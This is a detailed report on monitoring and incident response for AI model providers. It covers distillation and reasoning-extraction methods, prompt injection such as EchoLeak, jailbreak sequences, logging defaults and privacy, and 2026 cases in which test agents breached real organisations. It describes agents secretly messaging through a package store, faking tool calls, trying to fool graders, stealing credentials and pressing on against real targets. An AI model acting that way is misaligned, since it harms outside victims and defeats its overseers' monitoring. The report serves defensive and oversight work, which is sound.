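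Outsiders can't check the attributions because the companies have published their conclusions but not the logs. Anthropic says it relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It also says Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has a policy interest in the conclusion because it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and that OpenAI did not say how many of the users it found were linked to Moonshot. Google attributed the attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world but named none of them.

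### Copying the hidden reasoning

Many of these campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before answering. Providers usually show customers only a summary of this text. In Google's case, attackers prompted Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attack in real time.

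OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another method of extracting a model's reasoning. As Tom's Hardware explains, OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block. The software returns the block with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. This design created a new route for extraction. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out, so they didn't have to break the encryption or enter a database.

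A provider can detect this method if it keeps a hash of each block and records which account received it. A block sent back from a different account is suspicious almost regardless of the prompt's content, although a company moving a conversation between two of its own accounts would trigger the same alert. OpenAI says it closed the pathway that let people replay another user's block and added a check that holds back streamed text if it might expose reasoning.

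OpenAI tested its newer safeguards with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. The attackers' average success rate in recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. It also reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, so the attempts have continued.

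Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A company can measure this only for campaigns it has found, so the figure presumably excludes any that moved to a route it doesn't monitor. Buying conversations is one such route, and Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

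Protecting the reasoning may also help less than these figures suggest. In an OpenAI study described by OKDiario, a student model trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first than one trained only on summaries. After further training, it stayed ahead only when given the most computing power tested.

The main source of false alarms is honest customers whose prompts resemble distillation requests. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists common distillation requests and warns that each also has harmless uses. The last column of the next table gives a harmless use for each.

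| Request | What a distiller gains | A harmless customer who might send it |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard problem and show every step | Examples of reasoning to train on | A mathematics tutoring site |
| Criticise and improve this chain of reasoning | Clues to how the model structures its thinking | A researcher checking a proof |
| Grade this answer and explain the criteria | Judgements that can steer another model's training | A company testing its own chatbot |
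| Answer prompts that another model has also answered | Feedback that makes the copy harder to tell from the original | A buyer comparing two suppliers |
| Produce thousands of varied examples | Ready-made training data | A bank that can't use real customer records in tests |

Anthropic's three hallmarks of distillation are a huge volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. The bank in the last row could easily show the first two, and the tutoring site could show the third. But each would normally have one account in its own name, so fraudulent or linked accounts are the more useful signal.

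### Prompt injection and attempts to defeat safeguards

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, as with the white line in the insurer's email. The person who sends the request is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak that person is the attacker. Logs should distinguish the two, because the provider should warn the account's owner about a prompt injection but might suspend the account for a jailbreak.

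In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a well-known demonstration of injection. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, put internal data into the web address of an image. The user's software would then contact that address and deliver the data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The useful events in such an attack come at the end of the request, when the answer includes a link that points to an unfamiliar site and contains a long string of characters, and the user's software immediately connects to that site. The provider's output filter can catch the link, but only the customer's network records show the connection.

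For jailbreaks, the sequence of requests often matters more than any one prompt. An account that receives five refusals, rewords the question each time and then gets a long answer is worth investigating. Attackers also invent harmless reasons for asking. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT31, a hacking group based in China, posed as a security researcher testing a tool and had Gemini analyse test results against specific US targets. Another group, UNC795, triggered safety systems when it tried to build tools that broke Google's rules, and Gemini did not comply. A refusal prevents harm but is still worth logging, since it can lead investigators to the rest of an account's activity.

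Security work is also the main source of false alarms. Professional testers ask the same questions as APT31 and truthfully give the same explanation. Articles about prompt injection contain sample attacks, so summarising one will set off a filter that looks for such text. Even a small error rate matters on a large service. In a study from January 2025, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with 100 million ordinary requests a day, that would be 380,000 extra refusals a day, far too many for people to review.

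Tool calls can help to distinguish real injections from text that only mentions them. Suppose the insurer's model only summarises an article about hidden instructions, but after processing the malicious email it attempts a tool call to send a customer's file to a stranger. In the second case, the tool call and the filter's warning together are stronger evidence of an injection than either alone.

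### Denial of service and runaway cost

Attackers can overload a model service with a flood of requests or with a few that require a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues (2025) hid decoy puzzles in documents that reasoning models were asked to use. The answers stayed correct, but the models took up to 46 times as long to produce them. A limit on requests per minute doesn't detect the second kind of attack, so the provider also has to record processing time and token counts, including hidden reasoning tokens.

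Runaway cost often involves no attacker. Suppose a program calls a model in a loop and sends the whole conversation back each time. If every turn adds t tokens, the total input after n turns is

t × n(n + 1)/2

A loop that adds 2,000 tokens per turn and resends the full context each time uses about 40 million input tokens over 200 turns. At $3 per million tokens, this costs $120, and a hundred such loops running overnight cost $12,000. The number of requests looks modest throughout, so a better signal is the number of input tokens per request, which rises steadily and never drops.

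A distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send requests at once, is easy to confuse with popularity because both cause a steep rise in requests from many places. When ChatGPT suffered an outage in November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first blamed demand for features the company had presented two days earlier. OpenAI later reported an abnormal traffic pattern reflecting such an attack.

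If customers' software retries three times after every failure, a service that fails completely receives four times its normal traffic. Analysts can distinguish this from a flood because the errors come before the extra requests rather than after them. New customers after a product launch tend to ask varied questions, whereas attackers may repeat the same requests or never collect the answers.

### What cloud services log by default

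Many customers use models through a cloud company, whose default settings determine which of these records exist. The table lists the defaults from the companies' 2025 documentation. The companies revise these defaults and sometimes make exceptions for particular models, so a customer should check the settings for each model it uses.

| Service | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the customer turns it on | Prompts the host may keep for its own purposes |
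|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Most direct calls to a model, with caller and time but no prompt; searchable for 90 days | Full prompts and answers, for as long as the customer chooses | None in ordinary use |
| Azure OpenAI | Administrative changes, for 90 days; usage totals | A record of each request, without the prompt | Up to 30 days for abuse review; approved customers can opt out |
| Google Vertex AI | Administrative changes, for 400 days; usage totals | Access records for model calls, for 30 days unless changed; full prompts and answers | Cached for up to 24 hours; up to 30 days if a safety system flags the account |

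By default, Bedrock, Azure and Vertex do not give customers a stored copy of their prompts. After a key is stolen, a Bedrock customer with default settings can see which identity called which model and from where. An Azure or Vertex customer may have only usage totals and the bill, which show that something happened but don't identify the program or person responsible.

This also explains why the intruders Sysdig described first checked whether prompt logging was on. With logging off, the owner would see the calls but not their content. Amazon records this check by default, so the owner can raise an alert when an unfamiliar identity makes it.

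The 30-day copies that some hosts keep for abuse review do not replace the customer's own log, because the host decides what to keep and the customer normally can't search it. For example, an insurer that wants to know which client files its assistant read during an attack needs to have turned on its own logging beforehand.

### Detection against privacy

Providers need to compare requests across accounts and weeks to detect coordinated misuse, but deleting each request immediately best protects privacy. The first Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days by Anthropic's count. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days would have lost those from the first 15 days by the time the campaign ended.

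Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding. Filters can still examine the text as it passes through, and the provider still has token counts, times and account details. But the provider can't search the text of past requests, so if it discovers a new jailbreak in June, it can't check who used it in May. Providers usually grant such contracts only to customers they have approved, which reduces the risk but doesn't help if someone steals an approved customer's key.

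In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also recognises network security as a legitimate reason for processing personal data, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A provider can therefore keep prompts for security but has to justify how long it keeps them, and the possibility that they will be useful later is a weak justification. Courts can also require providers to keep data for longer. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. Customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt.

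Prompts can also contain secrets belonging to people who never agreed to share them. The Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own users' questions to Claude. The forwarded material included working credentials for a Russian government database and text from a Chinese police case-management system. By this account, Anthropic held sensitive data from people who thought they were using another company's model. An intruder who broke into such a log could gain access to many other organisations, so stored prompts need protection much like that given to stored passwords.

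Software can remove recognisable secrets before it writes the log. This works well for cloud keys, which have a fixed format, and badly for a sentence such as "the password is my daughter's name". Providers can also store something less revealing than the prompt:

- **A hash** shows whether two prompts are identical, but a distiller who varies one word of the template avoids a match. Anyone who obtains the log can also hash likely prompts and compare, unless the provider mixes a secret key into the calculation.
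- **Fingerprints of word runs** survive small changes, because most of the runs stay the same. They support the template comparison described above, but they reveal more than a single hash.
- **Embeddings**, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can match paraphrases. They are a poor form of privacy protection. Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings.
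- **Summaries** can show patterns without individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic built Clio, which has a model summarise conversations without private details and then groups similar ones. It exposed a network of accounts writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation.
- **Classifier scores** take up almost no space and contain no text. Investigators can't recalculate them with a better classifier later, and a score of 0.8 does not show what the person asked.

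Providers can combine these with different time limits. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, but deleted most business customers' prompts within 30 days. This keeps text longest for the requests most likely to matter. But the spam network and the distillation campaigns consisted largely of requests that looked harmless one at a time, so a rule that keeps only flagged text would discard much of the evidence. For cases like these, a provider would do better to keep fingerprints of every prompt for several months and the full text for a few days.

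### NIST on monitoring deployed systems

NIST collected practitioners' views on these problems for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Workshop participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The paper divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society.

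The categories overlap, and distillation could fall under either security or compliance. If a company assigns these to separate teams, it could easily end up with neither team responsible for distillation. Participants said that many organisations barely monitor breaches of their terms.

Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to running a reliable service, but it hinders security just as much, because the filter, the model and the tools may each keep a separate log of a request like the insurer's. Participants also complained that it is often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond when software finds an anomaly. They repeatedly mentioned the cost of monitoring, and some said that organisations avoid monitoring because of it.

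Participants asked how to review logs without intruding on users' privacy. Publishing only aggregated results, as Clio does, partly addresses this, though Tamkin and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Removing names is not enough either, because the times and details of a user's activity may identify them.

The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common those problems are. Most of its evidence is anonymous remarks and other authors' opinions, and the workshops took place before the distillation campaigns of 2026. It does not propose a logging standard, retention period or detection threshold.

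Promises of confidentiality to business customers may prevent companies from sharing what they find, but providers have started to share information about distillation. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes an information-sharing arrangement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and authorities. To search its own logs, another provider may need only network addresses, payment details of fraudulent accounts and prompt templates, so neither company has to hand over a customer's conversations. The recipient still has to verify a match, since a reseller's address may also carry traffic from people unconnected to the distillation campaign.

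## Events caused by the provider's own AI agents

Providers also run their own models as agents in training, tests and daily engineering work. For some tests, they deliberately switch off the filters that customers get. Between April and July 2026, agents acted against real organisations during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates companies' models.

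### Why agents need separate treatment

Agents often need real credentials to do their work. At OpenAI, agents without internet access got software from an internal package store. Many research agents shared one credential for the store, so a login did not show which agent was using it.

Agents also work quickly and in parallel. According to OpenAI's technical report, in July 2026 agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An agent that finds a password can pass it to hundreds of others, so stopping that agent may not end the attack.

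A breach can also look like the assigned task. In a cybersecurity test, the agent is supposed to scan machines, look for weak passwords and break in. If it does this to a stranger's server, the commands may be identical except for the address, so an analyst needs to know which targets the test allowed.

### What to record

| Record | What it should contain | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Run number, model version, the person who started it, and a credential of its own | OpenAI's agents shared a credential |
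| Task and authorised scope | The assignment, the permitted targets and whether the agent may use the internet | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to search |
| Tool calls | Each command, its result and the exact time, stored outside the agent's reach | Some OpenAI agents faked tool calls in their transcripts |
| Network destinations | Every address the agent tries to reach, including refused attempts | Nobody noticed that a supposedly closed Anthropic test had internet access |
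| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient and text, plus unexpected files in shared storage | OpenAI's agents built a message board in the package store |

OpenAI gives its models an official tool for working together, but a log of that tool would not have recorded the message board. Any storage that two agents can access may become a channel between them, so the provider has to monitor shared storage too.

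The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is also worth keeping because it can show whether the agent recognised that a target was real. The run's record should list the safeguards that were on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of every such incident to establish which ones were on, according to The Decoder.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task is to exploit a given flaw in a program. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI tested has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with tasks they could not solve looked for ways to cheat, so a provider has good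 reason to monitor such runs more closely.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

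OpenAI had received several warnings by then. The next table lists the main signals in its report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
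| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package store | Responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level access, and rebuilt the service; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 9 July | Network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet | None described; the agent later got out another way |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests |

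The alert on 27 June was correct, and the responders worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board. They failed at triage, perhaps because network scanning is expected in a cyber test. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July, agents had a new board running. It stored messages in a different form, so a search for the old kind of file could have missed it.

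Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The contents of the package store were another possible signal. METR's data came from a part of the store that held about 20 million files and folders, about 1.2 million of them belonging to the message board. A first look at the rest suggested that less than 5% came from ordinary package use. A regular check for entries that were not packages might have exposed the problem well before the alert of 19 July, since OpenAI dates the first arbitrary file written by an agent to 20 April, 90 days earlier.

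Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Dubach, the attack reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and access was cut off on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

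The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into a different target, OpenAI's own infrastructure. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The companies established the connection by comparing records, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

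### How investigators reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face built a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the guardrails on outside providers' models could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face therefore analysed the events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A provider would benefit from choosing and testing a model for this work before an incident.

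METR worked from the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The companies' timelines may also conflict. Dubach puts the first recovered administrator-level command on an outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34. If both refer to the same machine, one set of records is missing seven and a half hours.

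At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Records from the network or the target machine would help settle such questions, provided the agent can't write to them.

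METR had so much data that it had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of free computing credits over six days. The agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigation.

METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the table above relies on OpenAI's own account of the alerts and decisions.

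### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest breaches dated from April.

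All six runs involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs tests for Anthropic. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access enabled.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target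 was real.

Anthropic had the evidence in its transcripts but had generally reviewed only a sample of them after the tests. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones, and a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

A network log would have been a better place to look, because a test without internet access should produce no outside connections, and even one connection to a public address is enough to justify an alert. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

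Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity. The public package registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but this did not lead anyone to trace it to Anthropic.

### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems on 28 July. AISI began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily.

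In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity ran from 25 to 28 July, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

About 8% of AISI's runs were bad, compared with roughly 1 in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. Anthropic's review covered a wide range of tests, many of which presumably had no open route to the internet, so the difference doesn't show that AISI's agents were more dangerous.

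Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. This also made the analysts' job harder, because they had no written list of permitted targets to compare with the traffic. AISI declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environments.

### How long detection took

The table covers the incidents that these organisations disclosed in July and August 2026.

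| Incident | Date of event | Date detected | Date disclosed | Detecting party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access in OpenAI's training | From 12 May | About 26 May | By 26 August | An OpenAI team |
| Compromise of OpenAI's package store | From 26 June | 27 June (related scan); 5 July (administrator-level access) | By 26 August | OpenAI's monitoring and responders |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July; 20 July | 16 July; 21 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
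| Break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April (exact dates unknown) | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic; two victims noticed nothing, the third is unknown |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI |

Hugging Face cut off the attackers about two days after they entered its production systems, but OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' part in the attack. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for at least 85 days. This delay is on record partly because Anthropic searched old transcripts, so a company that never does so would appear to detect breaches faster.

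### What the companies changed

OpenAI's main change is to have software read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It had already begun to monitor whole sequences of actions by one internal model, after the unexpected failures described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026) reports that this requires around 20% more computing power.

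OpenAI wants these monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June. If responders had followed it on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

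OpenAI is also developing a way to stop runs automatically when nobody answers an on-call page. Its other additions include sensors on individual machines, decoys, and regular automated attempts to break its own controls. A new protocol will list unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate and specify who may halt a run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

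OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour. Canale's detectors did far worse on attacks devised after tuning, and OpenAI's monitoring could too. OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal because staff have to pause a run whenever they are unsure.

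Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier. If an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent transcripts of its internal tests and found several configuration errors that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

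Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules. They should check before each test that the environment is closed, and confirm that the task can be solved. Their prompts should include "You should not access the internet" rather than a statement that there is no internet access. They should give a monitor the permitted scope and have it track the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, ending any run that leaves that scope. These rules address most of the gaps in the July incidents, but Anthropic does not explain how it will check that testers follow them.

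When Anthropic reviewed its training environments earlier in 2026, human reviewers mistakenly dismissed some automated flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Monitoring reasoning also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. METR noticed that the agents at OpenAI aimed to alter the record of their actions but not to disguise their reasoning. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning could change this. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and has since added technical safeguards against this. It also modified the classifier it uses during training to give models less incentive to learn to evade it.

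### Models as insiders in the EU Code

Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code of Practice covers insider threats from models as well as people. The threats from models include copying themselves out of the provider's systems and committing sabotage. The main measure for signatories against these is running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), for example on virtual machines. The other measures are background checks on staff, training in recognising insider threats, and checks for tampering with training data.

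The appendix covered this kind of insider before the 2026 incidents, but the Code's security measures focus on protecting the provider's unreleased models, and the incidents mostly harmed other organisations. Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself out, and OpenAI's report describes no theft of weights by its agents.

OpenAI also had sandboxes, and its monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The measures listed in the appendix do not include a written scope for each agent, a log of messages between agents, or a rule on when to stop a run. A provider could therefore adopt every listed measure and still let a run like that of 27 June continue.

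## When an event becomes an incident that must be reported

When OpenAI's responders let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June 2026, they apparently had no written rule that classified the agents' message board as an incident. A provider needs its own incident criteria before an alert arrives. It also needs to know the legal criteria for mandatory reporting, because an event can meet one set and not the other.

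### Severity levels and the decision to declare

Many organisations grade incidents on a scale of three to five levels, usually with 1 as the worst. The table shows an invented scale for a model provider.

| Level | Example | Who leads | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | An engineer reads a checkpoint outside the scheduler and can explain why | Analyst | Record the cause and correct the procedure |
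| 3 | An account has access to the weights that nobody requested, but has not used it | Security team | Remove the access that day and look for similar accounts |
| 2 | Nobody can explain why an account read a complete unreleased checkpoint; an agent reaches the internet from a closed test | On-call incident commander | Revoke the credential or pause the run within 30 minutes |
| 1 | Weights leave the provider's systems; an agent enters another organisation's systems | Incident commander and a senior executive | Stop the activity, call the lawyers and warn anyone affected |

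The 03:00 checkpoint reads would start at level 2 on suspicion alone. Any responder should be able to raise the level, but lowering it should require a second person and a written reason.

Declaring an incident puts one person in charge and opens a formal record. It should also suspend the automatic deletion of relevant logs. The record has to show when staff learned each fact, because legal deadlines usually run from when the company knew something or had good reason to suspect it.

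The internal level does not determine whether the law requires a report. Stolen weights are a level 1 incident for almost any provider, but the three US state laws described below might not require a report. A death linked to a chatbot's advice may require a report in the EU even if every security system looks normal. Lawyers therefore need to see the safety team's cases as well as the security team's.

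### The EU AI Act and Commitment 9

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission (2025) quotes this definition in draft guidance that does not cover the most advanced general-purpose models.

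Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (in practice, the most advanced ones) to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's Code of Practice does. A signatory has to send its first report within:

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
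- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of this is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the provider's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the provider does not yet have some of this information, it records that it is missing.

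Signatories must send updates on unresolved cases at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving them. For example, a provider that learns of a theft on 1 March must report it by 6 March. If it reports the theft on 6 March, it must send updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the case on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

The final report must include a root cause analysis with the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but this doesn't recover prompts they have already deleted.

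According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025), regulators presume that signatories comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still comply with Article 55 but can choose another method.

### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

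1. unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

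A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have taken a specific kind of action, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-part definition. The original Act had a lower threshold. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, unauthorised access to weights could count as an incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

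Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A pre-passage version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the definition, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other states' definitions, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives its deadline as 72 hours.

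| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training computation that brings a model under the rules | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Does unauthorised access to weights count without physical harm? | Yes under the Code, if the breach is serious; doubtful under the Act alone | No | No | No |
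| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe it |
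| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California |
| Later reports | Every four weeks, then a final report | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| First anonymised annual report by the state | Not applicable | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

A 72-hour deadline includes weekends. If an investigator establishes the key facts at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The states ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and, in California and New York, whether the event involved internal use of the model.

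### Three events under these rules

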